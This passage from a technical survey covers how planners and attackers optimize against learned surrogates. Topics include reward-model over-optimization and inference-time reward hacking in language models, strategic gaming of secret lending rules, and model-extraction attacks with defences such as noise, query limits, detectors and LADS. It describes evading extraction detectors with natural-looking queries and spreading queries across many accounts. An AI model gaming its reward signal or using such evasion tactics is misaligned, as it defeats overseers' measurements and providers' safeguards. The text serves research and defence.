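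$$\frac{dU}{d\theta} = \frac{dU}{dx^*}\cdot\frac{dx^*}{d\hat q}\cdot\frac{d\hat q}{d\theta}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the surrogate's prediction, $x^*$ is the plan made from it and $U$ is the plan's true value. The last factor is the ordinary gradient of the surrogate. The middle factor is the rate at which the plan changes with the prediction. Researchers compute it by differentiating the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that an optimal plan satisfies. The planning problem in security games is usually not convex, so Perrault and colleagues replace it near the solver's answer with a quadratic problem. This quadratic problem has the same gradient when that answer is a strict local optimum.

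In the loan example with a limit on the sum of squared changes, the gradient for the applicant who has swapped the weights is about +0.17 for saving and −0.14 for bills. Training therefore raises the weight on saving and lowers the weight on bills. It never corrects their overall size, because doubling both leaves the plan unchanged. In the original version, where all the effort goes into one feature, a small change in the weights usually leaves the plan unchanged too. The gradient is then zero and doesn't indicate how to improve the weights.

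The first factor in the chain rule raises a harder problem. It requires the true value of plans that the defender has never tried, while past attacks show only how the attacker responded to past defences. Perrault and colleagues solve this by assuming that the attacker picks target $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\omega p_i + \phi_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the target is guarded, $\phi_i$ is its attractiveness and $\omega$ is a known negative number. Suppose $\omega = -4$, and attackers choose two targets equally often even though the defender guards one 10% of the time and the other 30%. The second must then be more attractive by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. With these values, the defender can calculate the response to any other defence. The method depends on that formula, so it does not remove the need for data or assumptions about untried plans.

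In simulations with 100 features per target, 50 training games and five observed attacks per game, decision-focused learning gave better defences than two-stage learning. The difference narrowed with more data. With few features, a two-stage method that used early stopping and other protection against overfitting did better.

Perrault and colleagues also used records of people playing the attacker in 44 games with eight targets and 44 with 24. The largest advantages over the two-stage method, across different numbers of observed attacks, were 28% with eight targets and 66% with 24. These percentages appear to compare how much each method improved on a defender who treats all targets alike. The advantage was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with eight. The researchers scored the new defences against a model fitted to the players' choices in the test games, rather than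 having people play against them.

The decision-focused surrogates had 2–20% higher prediction error than the two-stage ones, even where they produced much better defences. In the simulations, their errors were smaller on the targets that contributed most to the defender's expected result than on the others. Two-stage surrogates made errors of about the same size on both.

This training is expensive because the planner has to solve and differentiate the planning problem at every step. Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Learning Compact Quality-aware Surrogates for Optimization Problems*, note that the time for this grows with the cube of the number of decision variables. Training can also get stuck where the gradient is zero or at a poor local optimum. They therefore plan with a smaller set of variables $y$, each of which moves many of the original ones together:

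$$x = Py$$

Training adjusts the matrix $P$ along with the prediction model. Wang and colleagues call this smaller planning problem a surrogate, but the prediction model is a surrogate in the sense used so far.

They tested the method on a game in which a defender places checkpoints on a network and an attacker tries to reach a target. They used 35 examples for training and five to decide when to stop training, and cut the number of variables to a tenth. Averaged over 30 runs, the smaller problem gave lower regret and trained faster than full decision-focused learning. In a portfolio problem, which is convex and so has no poor local optima, the two methods produced plans of similar quality, but the smaller problem was seven times faster.

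Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained for one decision may be less useful for others. The example with three targets shows how much less useful it can be. With two guards instead of one, the best plan guards the first two targets 75% of the time each and the third half the time, so an attack succeeds 25% of the time. The estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which were ideal for one guard, lead the defender to guard the first two targets all the time and leave the third open. The attacker then picks the third and always succeeds. A planner whose manipulation budget may change therefore has a reason to prefer a surrogate that predicts well in general. Otherwise, the planner has to retrain the surrogate for each budget.

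## How hard to search when data are limited

Once the surrogate is fixed, the planner must choose how thoroughly to search it. Stopping too early misses good plans, but searching too far leads to **over-optimization**, where the surrogate's score keeps rising while the true score stalls or falls. This happens because the search finds more and more inputs that the surrogate overrates.

The best measurements come from work on language models. Developers fit a surrogate, called a reward model, to judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then search for responses that the reward model scores highly. Here, human judgement is the scoring function and the developer is the planner.

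### Best-of-N and the divergence budget

In **best-of-N** selection, the planner draws $N$ candidates at random from some source, scores each on the surrogate, and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model wrote the candidates, a small surrogate chose among them, and the score from a much larger model counted as the true one:

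| $N$ | Chosen answer | Surrogate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten candidates were enough to include the right answer, but a hundred also included a bad answer that the surrogate scored far higher. Adding candidates never lowers the surrogate's score for the selected answer, but the true score can rise or fall. The larger model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge. Results for a single question are erratic, so researchers average over many.

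They measure search effort by how far the search shifts the distribution of outputs away from the source. If the source produces output $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the search produces it with probability $\pi(y)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the outputs of the search. The **divergence budget** $K$ is the limit on this quantity. Best-of-N uses

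$$K = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To see why, let $u$ be a candidate's percentile on the surrogate, from 0 to 1. All $N$ candidates fall below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the winner's percentile has density $Nu^{N-1}$, while a random candidate's has density 1. The average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ for the winner is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ is $-1/N$. With natural logarithms, $K$ is 1.4 for $N=10$, 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $N=60{,}000$. The calculation assumes that no two candidates tie. For language models the formula is an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*

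Best-of-N is crude, but it uses its budget $K$ well. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) computed the highest surrogate score that any method could reach for a given $K$ on two tasks. Best-of-N came close to this limit throughout, while three popular training methods fell well short. At the largest values of $K$, however, getting close took almost 10,000 candidates per prompt.

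### The rise and fall of the true score

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters as the true scoring function. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each. They trained surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The gold model could score any response, so they could track both the true score and the surrogate's score as they searched harder.

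The true score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt K$, the average gain from best-of-N followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how fast the surrogate's errors erode it. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. They chose this formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to score well, followed a slightly different curve and used far more $K$ to make the same progress. The same value of $K$ therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for different methods.

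Random noise in the surrogate cannot explain the fall. Suppose true scores and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances $v$ and $w$. A response that the surrogate puts $s$ above average is then, on average, truly better than average by

$$\frac{v}{v+w}\,s$$

When the surrogate's errors have the same variance as the true scores, the planner can expect half the score the surrogate predicts. This is the optimizer's curse again, but searching harder still raises the true score. It can fall only if the errors get worse as the search moves away from the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the surrogate may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

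Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how quickly such errors can take over. Best-of-N makes any given response at most $N$ times as likely as it was in the source. If the surrogate's mean squared error on responses from the source is $\varepsilon^2$, its mean squared error on the chosen responses can therefore be as high as $N\varepsilon^2$. A typical error of 0.01 can become 0.1 with a hundred candidates and 1 with ten thousand. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss compared with a better way of responding is

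$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where $C$ is larger if the source seldom produces the better responses. More candidates reduce the first term and increase the second, and the best $N$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/\sqrt M$ with $M$ training examples, this $N$ grows like $M^{1/3}$, so eight times as much data justifies only twice as many candidates.

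In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that would make the best $N$ easy to find: as $N$ grows, the average true score changes direction at most once. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 for candidates in the surrogate's top 0.001%, 0 for the rest of the top 0.1%, 1 for the rest of the top 10%, and 0 for all others. The average true score is then about 0.95 with 50 candidates, 0.06 with 5,000 and 0.99 with 500,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the true score changes direction at most once as the surrogate's score rises, which is a reasonable assumption for many surrogates but is not guaranteed.

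Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. More comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimization, but they found no clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on data size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one on the same 2,000 comparisons left the true score unchanged, while one epoch on 8,000 raised it substantially. Validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four, and 0.655 after one epoch on 8,000, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing.

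### A law for data and search effort together

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found a formula that includes both. Their model has a large universe of possible responses. Each has its own true score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The planner has the results of $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing anything about the scores. However the planner uses them, the average true gain $\Delta$ over the source is at most

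$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Search effort and data each set an upper limit, and the lower of the two applies. The proof treats them separately.

The ceiling from search effort relies on the fact that the source picks responses without regard to their true scores. A standard inequality in information theory says that the average of any quantity $f$ under the new distribution is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Taking $f$ to be $t$ times the gain, for any positive number $t$, gives

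$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The number of comparisons limits the planner's average gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing an unseen one yields no gain on average. Even with the exact scores of all the compared responses, the planner could do no better than take the highest. The highest of $m$ independent normal scores is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Counting an unseen response as one more option brings the average number of options to at most $1+2pM$, so the average gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

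Aouad and colleagues also show that a planner can get fairly close to these ceilings. Their planner takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking. When $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are both large, the gain is close to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

Because $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, this falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. The same holds if some noisy labels mark the worse response as better, although the planner may then need more data to get as close to the bound.

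The paper advises letting $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$, because searching less wastes data and searching more risks over-optimization. The theorem limits what the best possible planner can do, so it does not predict that the true score will fall. The planner in the proof uses a surrogate equal to the expected true score given the data, so its gain levels off without falling. The true score falls in practice because trained surrogates have extra errors.

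### What the experiment found

For the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters compared responses to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained surrogates with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding whole prompts at a time. They tested each surrogate on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average true gain at any $N$ up to 8,192. They then fitted curves of the form $a+b\,g(M)$ to ten data sizes. For the smallest surrogate, the results were:

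| $g(M)$ | $R^2$ with exact labels | $R^2$ with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation that the curve explains. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but for this surrogate it can hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. When these two curves are scaled to agree at both ends of the range tested, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger surrogates with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better, but only by small margins. For example, with the 4-billion-parameter surrogate and a smoother search method, the $R^2$ was 0.970 for $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 0.963 for $\log M$.

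The returns to data are small. With $p=1$, the data ceiling is $3.77\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.16\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by about 37%. Doubling the 300,000 comparisons would add less than 3%.

But the percentage depends on $p$. With $p=0.005$, the ceiling is lower but roughly doubles over the same range, from $1.97\sigma$ to $4.00\sigma$. A small $p$ may describe the experiment better. The search stopped at $N=8{,}192$, where $K$ is 8.0, so with $p=1$ the search ceiling would be the lower of the two from about 1,500 comparisons onward, but the measured gains kept growing well beyond that. Either $p$ was effectively below about 0.5%, or the surrogates were so far below both ceilings that neither limited them.

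### Why the loan applicant learns so much faster

In the loan example, increasing the number of observations from 25 to 1,600 almost eliminated the expected gap. Every observation helped the applicant estimate the same two weights, which determine the score of every possible plan.

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, so more data only enlarges the pool from which the planner can make an informed choice. The best option in a larger pool is only slightly better. To double $\sqrt{2\log m}$, the planner has to go from $m$ known options to $m^4$, for example from 10 to 10,000.

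Most real scoring functions lie somewhere between these extremes, and so does the experiment. All the test prompts were new, so the surrogates scored responses they hadn't seen in training. If responses had nothing in common, the surrogates would have gained nothing. They must have learned features that good responses share, as the loan applicant does, yet the gains still grew as slowly as the model with unrelated responses suggests. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curve better than it explains why the curve has that shape. The true scores weren't normally distributed either. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the tail of bad responses was longer than the tail of good ones.

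These developers also differ from someone gaming a score because they own the surrogate and the language model, and can generate hundreds of thousands of comparisons. In addition, $K$ limits how much the distribution of outputs changes, while a manipulation budget limits how far one item's features may move. The closest match is an attacker who uses best-of-N, generating many versions of an email or an application and submitting the one that scores best on the surrogate. Such an attacker might see scores instead of comparisons, which would make the surrogate more accurate but would not raise the data ceiling, because the proof already assumes that the planner knows the exact score of every compared response. The experiment used a gold model throughout, so it is unknown whether human judgements or a lender's decisions would give the same curve.

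### Searching more cautiously

A planner can also change what the search maximizes, for example by training several surrogates and distrusting plans on which they disagree. Suppose five surrogates score plan A at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and plan B at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Plan B has the higher mean, 0.56 against 0.50, but only because one surrogate scores it at 2.0. A planner who ranks plans by their lowest score picks A, as does one who subtracts half the variance from the mean, which leaves A at about 0.50 and B at about 0.30.

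Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with groups of five surrogates trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, the groups improved the final true score over single surrogates by up to about 30% when the labels were exact, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty led to no over-optimization, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Groups helped at every training set size tested, so their benefit adds to that of more data. They take more memory and computation than a single surrogate. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating the uncertainty of a single surrogate.

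Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, after experiments that included real human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five surrogates from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two surrogates from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 candidates more than half the time. Groups of surrogates from different pretraining runs worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses chosen by such a group beat the original model's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a group from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single surrogate. A larger model, trained on the same preference data, judged the results.

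The groups of surrogates failed when all the members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against one group, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. Every surrogate in the group rewarded these features, so the planner could not detect the mistake by checking whether the surrogates disagreed.

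Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if a planner averages $n$ independently trained surrogates, the true score of the resulting plan converges, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, to the score the planner would get by averaging infinitely many. If the surrogates' errors cancel out on average, this limit is the score the planner would get by optimizing the true score directly. If the surrogates share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it, as when an attacker trains ten surrogates on the same unrepresentative records.

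Huang and colleagues use a single surrogate but limit how much a high score can count. In the standard form of reinforcement learning with a penalty on $K$, the ideal solution multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat f/\lambda}$, where $\hat f$ is the surrogate's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.2$, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its probability by a further $e^5$, or about 148. Their pessimistic rule instead multiplies the probability by

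$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat f - \tau}{\beta}\right\}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\beta$ now sets the degree of caution. With $\beta=0.2$ and the threshold fixed, the same error adds at most 5 to the multiplier. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, which they prove is the best possible rate. Best-of-N can only guarantee $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in general, even with the best $N$. The pessimistic rule needs a minimum number of candidates to achieve this, roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, but drawing more than that does not weaken the guarantee. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic rule did not fall.

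A planner who can obtain some true scores can more simply measure where the true score peaks and stop the search there. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method that calculates the best number of candidates, $N$, from a sample with both true and surrogate scores. When $N$ is fixed, the method can instead calculate how strongly to favour candidates with high surrogate scores. In one test, they altered a surrogate so that its ranking was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With 50 or more candidates, favouring high surrogate scores less strongly improved the average true score by about 10% over always taking the highest. An attacker must query the target for each true score. Without queries, the attacker can check the surrogate only against past records, which may include few inputs like the ones a hard search finds.

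## What the defender can do: secrecy, noise and limits on data

Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret because they expect applicants to game any rule they know. But applicants may still be able to fit a surrogate to the decisions they see. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked whether a lender in that situation does better by hiding its rule or publishing it.

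### A small disagreement can misplace many people

In their model, a lender approves or rejects applicants with a rule $f$. Each applicant sees $m$ earlier cases with the lender's decisions, fits a surrogate $\hat f$, and makes the cheapest change that $\hat f$ approves, as long as approval is worth the cost. Let $\Delta_{\hat f}(x)$ be the features that an applicant starting at $x$ ends up with, and $\Delta_f(x)$ the features they would choose if they knew the rule. Three definitions follow:

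- The **disagreement set** contains the applicants for whom $f(x) \ne \hat f(x)$.
- The **enlargement set**, mentioned earlier, contains the applicants whose outcome depends on which of the two they respond to, so that $f(\Delta_f(x)) \ne f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))$.
- The **price of opacity** is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to $\hat f$, minus its error rate when they respond to $f$.

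Suppose each applicant has a single score, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and is truly creditworthy if it is 0 or more. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 without becoming more creditworthy. A lender who expects this sets the threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, every creditworthy applicant reaches it and nobody else can. If it keeps the threshold secret, applicants may get it slightly wrong:

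| Threshold applicants believe in | Disagreement set | Enlargement set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.05% of applicants | 47.7% of applicants |
| 2.01 | 0.05% | 0.4% |

Applicants who believe the threshold is 1.99 stop there and get rejected, including every creditworthy applicant who started below 2. Those who believe it is 2.01 overshoot slightly and pass, except for a few who think they can't quite reach it.

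More data make the error smaller but do not ensure that it falls in the harmless direction. If the estimate is equally likely to be slightly low or slightly high, the price of opacity stays near 24% however small the error becomes. When Ghalme and colleagues simulated this case, the price of opacity fell from about 50% with very few samples to about 30% with a hundred, then levelled off, even though the surrogate was by then almost identical to the rule.

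Everyone in the enlargement set would pass under disclosure and fails under secrecy. The reverse cannot happen, because an applicant who finds an affordable way to pass by luck would also have found one by knowing the rule. Secrecy therefore only ever adds rejections. It helps the lender if those extra rejections fall mainly on bad risks. Since the lender's errors under disclosure limit how many bad risks there are to remove,

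$$\text{price of opacity} \ \ge\ P(E) - 2\,\text{err}(f)$$

where $P(E)$ is the share of applicants in the enlargement set and $\text{err}(f)$ is the error rate under disclosure. Secrecy is certain to hurt a lender whose published rule makes few mistakes if the enlargement set is large.

### The loan experiment

Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending platform. Applicants could change six features, such as the amount requested and the share of their available card credit they were using. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had few samples, and still raised it by about 4 points when each had 4,096. Many applicants with 1,024 samples changed their features in the right direction but not by enough to reach the boundary, as in the threshold example.

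With the smallest samples, the lender rejected about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under disclosure. "Qualified" here means that the platform gave the loan a good credit grade, not that the borrower repaid. The researchers conclude that secrecy most harms people with few connections, because they see few other decisions. They illustrate this with five users of Prosper's social network, each of whom learns from friends and friends of friends. One would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all the people she could observe had been rejected. The changes she made based on her surrogate lost her the loan. Five cases are too few to show how common this harm is.

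In a variant of the experiment, applicants added a safety margin. This closed most of the gap only when they had about 1,000 samples and spent an extra 10% of their maximum budget.

The comparison also holds the rule fixed. In the threshold example, the lender chose 2 because it expected everyone to respond correctly. If secrecy stopped applicants from responding at all, the lender could set the threshold at 0 and make no mistakes. This fits the Prosper data, where an ordinary rule applied to applicants who changed nothing was about as accurate as the gaming-resistant rule under full disclosure. The losses came from keeping secret a rule that was designed to be disclosed.

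### When secrecy or partial disclosure wins

The same researchers found that the price of opacity was negative at every sample size for one population, a mixture of two normal distributions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows more precisely how a lender can benefit. In its model, applicants share a belief about which rule the lender may be using. The lender can narrow this belief by naming a set of possible rules, which must include the true one. For example, it might announce that it ignores collateral.

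In one example, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Approval is worth 1, and raising a score by one unit costs 1. The best published threshold is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 then finds it worthwhile to reach 2, so the lender is right about only 55% of applicants. Suppose instead that applicants think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 then adds only 0.1 to an applicant's expected gain, so it is worthwhile only for those who start above 1.9. If the threshold is actually 2, the lender accepts exactly the qualified applicants.

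This succeeds only while the belief is wrong. If confidence in a threshold of 1.8 fell to 85%, accuracy would be 97.5%. Below 80%, everyone above 1 would aim for 2, and accuracy would drop back to 55%. A single record of an applicant rejected with a score of 1.8 would rule out the lower threshold.

In both worked examples that Cohen and colleagues give to support partial disclosure, the lender would have done equally well by disclosing nothing. Partial disclosure can beat both full disclosure and none if applicants start with a different belief. Suppose applicants in the same example put 50% probability on a threshold of 1, 45% on 1.8 and 5% on 2. With no disclosure, only those above 1.95 take the last step, and accuracy is 97.5%. Announcing that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2 restores the original belief of 90% on 1.8 and 10% on 2, and raises accuracy to 100%. However, finding the best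 announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* reaches the opposite conclusion for a lender who is still learning the right rule as applicants arrive. If the lender hides the current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, with each rule counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. When the lender corrects a mistake, they therefore keep aiming at the old rule for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. In one construction, disclosing the rule leads to one mistake, while hiding it leads to on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ mistakes, or about ten if $\gamma=0.9$.

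Secrecy can also multiply the lender's mistakes by the number of starting points from which applicants can reach the same features. Applicants with wrong beliefs about the rule may change their features even when no change would help, so the lender can't tell where a rejected applicant started. These worst-case results assume that the lender learns without randomization, faces the least favourable sequence of applicants, and has a perfect rule available.

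In all three models, changing the features does not change whether an applicant is truly qualified. The models differ mainly in what the lender knows. Secrecy helps a lender who knows what applicants wrongly believe, can choose a rule to suit that belief, and can rely on the belief lasting. It backfires when qualified applicants must respond correctly to pass and the lender cannot predict how they will respond.

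### Rounding and noise

A defender can also make the attacker's data less informative. This leaves the target model unchanged, unlike training it at a lower learning rate (discussed in the section on training).

Rounding hides small differences between outputs. In the extraction example, rounding the lender's probabilities to one decimal place made the three queries useless. But the reported figure still changes from 0.4 to 0.5 when the true probability passes 0.45. The attacker can use the halving search for yes-or-no answers to find that this happens at 1.6 units of saving or 2.0 units of bills, which gives the ratio of the weights in about twenty queries.

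For an attacker who has only past records, rounding the scores acts like adding a little noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the rounding step. This noise mostly averages out if applicants' features vary enough. Rounding also gives honest applicants less information about how close they are to approval, but it doesn't change who is approved if the lender rounds only the score it reports.

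Random noise raises the surrogate's sampling error. Suppose the lender in the original loan example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score it reports. An attacker compares one unit of saving with one unit of bills, a true difference of 0.1 in score. To estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.05, the attacker has to make each query 200 times. Doubling the noise quadruples this number. But if the attacker can change each feature by ten units, the true difference is 1, and making each query twice gives the same relative precision. Noise therefore protects best when the attacker can test only small changes.

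The lender could give identical queries identical noise, so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. The attacker can then vary other features and average over those queries. Averaging works well for a surrogate with a few weights, because every query helps to estimate all of them, but less well for a neural network, which may fit the noise around each input.

A defender can systematically distort the model's answers to increase the surrogate's error in a way that more data do not fix. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence that returns wrong predictions only for queries unlike ordinary ones. This defence reduces the surrogate's accuracy most on unusual inputs, which attack plans often use. It also harms honest people with unusual circumstances, because they can receive wrong predictions.

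### Do altered answers protect a language model?

Extracting a language model usually means training a smaller model on its answers. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences. Three alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training. ADS and DOGe change how the model picks its words, and Trace Rewriting rewrites finished answers.

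The table gives the surrogate's average accuracy (%) on six tests after 1,000 queries. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the answers. SODA does the same, then trains the surrogate to prefer those answers to its own. QEDKS generates its questions from templates and adds follow-up questions.

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
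| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two cases the surrogate did slightly better with the defence. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between attacks to how each one uses the answers, but the amount of training may matter just as much. SeqKD made at most about 31 updates to the surrogate, while QEDKS made up to 125 at ten times the learning rate. A defence can't reduce learning much when little took place, so the small effects on SeqKD and SODA are weak evidence about the defences. Differences of less than a point could also be due to chance, because the researchers used a single random seed for extraction.

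### Query limits and detection

A query limit raises sampling error by restricting the size of the training set. How strict it must be depends on what each answer reveals. A limit of ten queries would not stop an applicant who needs three exact scores, but it would stop one who needs 400 noisy ones. The limit also hinders honest users who make many queries, and an attacker with 40 accounts can get around it by making ten queries from each.

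The language-model benchmark is only weak evidence that limiting queries does little. SeqKD's surrogate had an accuracy of 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The first 100 queries provided only three or four training updates, so nearly all of the accuracy at that point must have come from the model the attacker started with, and the result doesn't show that an attacker can extract a model with 100 queries. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's answers became less similar to the target's and much more repetitive, which suggests a training problem rather than a limit on what the data contain.

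Detection tries to stop the attacker before the data set is large enough. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on groups of 50 queries:

| Detector | SeqKD groups flagged | QEDKS groups flagged | Ordinary groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Two detectors flagged every group of QEDKS's generated questions, but no detector reliably flagged SeqKD's, which come from a fixed pool made up mostly of real users' prompts. The false-alarm rates were measured on only four ordinary groups, so a rate of 25% means one group was wrongly flagged. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary groups would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

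The researchers set the detectors to flag roughly 5% of ordinary groups. At that rate, an honest user who sends 1,000 queries has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if alarms are independent. A provider would therefore need more than one alarm before blocking anyone.

A detector may make the surrogate worse even if the attacker can evade it. To evade it, the attacker has to send natural-looking queries. The resulting data have the same correlations as ordinary records, so the attacker loses the main advantage of choosing the queries.

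Other defences in the benchmark try to identify a surrogate after training, which could deter attackers but does not affect their data. These defences were unreliable. One detector found overwhelming evidence of a hidden mark in a QEDKS surrogate trained on unmarked answers. Another method scored most extracted models as less related to the target than models with no connection to it.

### Making extra accounts less useful

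Attackers can get around per-account limits and detectors by splitting their queries among many accounts. Diao and colleagues say Anthropic has reported large campaigns of this kind against its models. Their defence, LADS, controls the random numbers that a generative model combines with a query to produce an output. The provider groups queries by meaning, then chooses the random numbers according to the group and how many queries the account has already made in it.

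Each account gets new random numbers every time, so a person with one account sees the same quality and variety as before. But the fifth query in a group gets the same random numbers on every account. In the simplest case, where users just ask for another image without submitting a query, 50 accounts that each collect 20,000 images have only 20,000 different images between them. If $K$ accounts make $T$ queries each, the usual bound on the surrogate's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$, which makes the bound about seven times larger with 50 accounts.

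Diao and colleagues tested this on language models by collecting answers to ten versions of each question. Same-group questions shared random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Test | Surrogate | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
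| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

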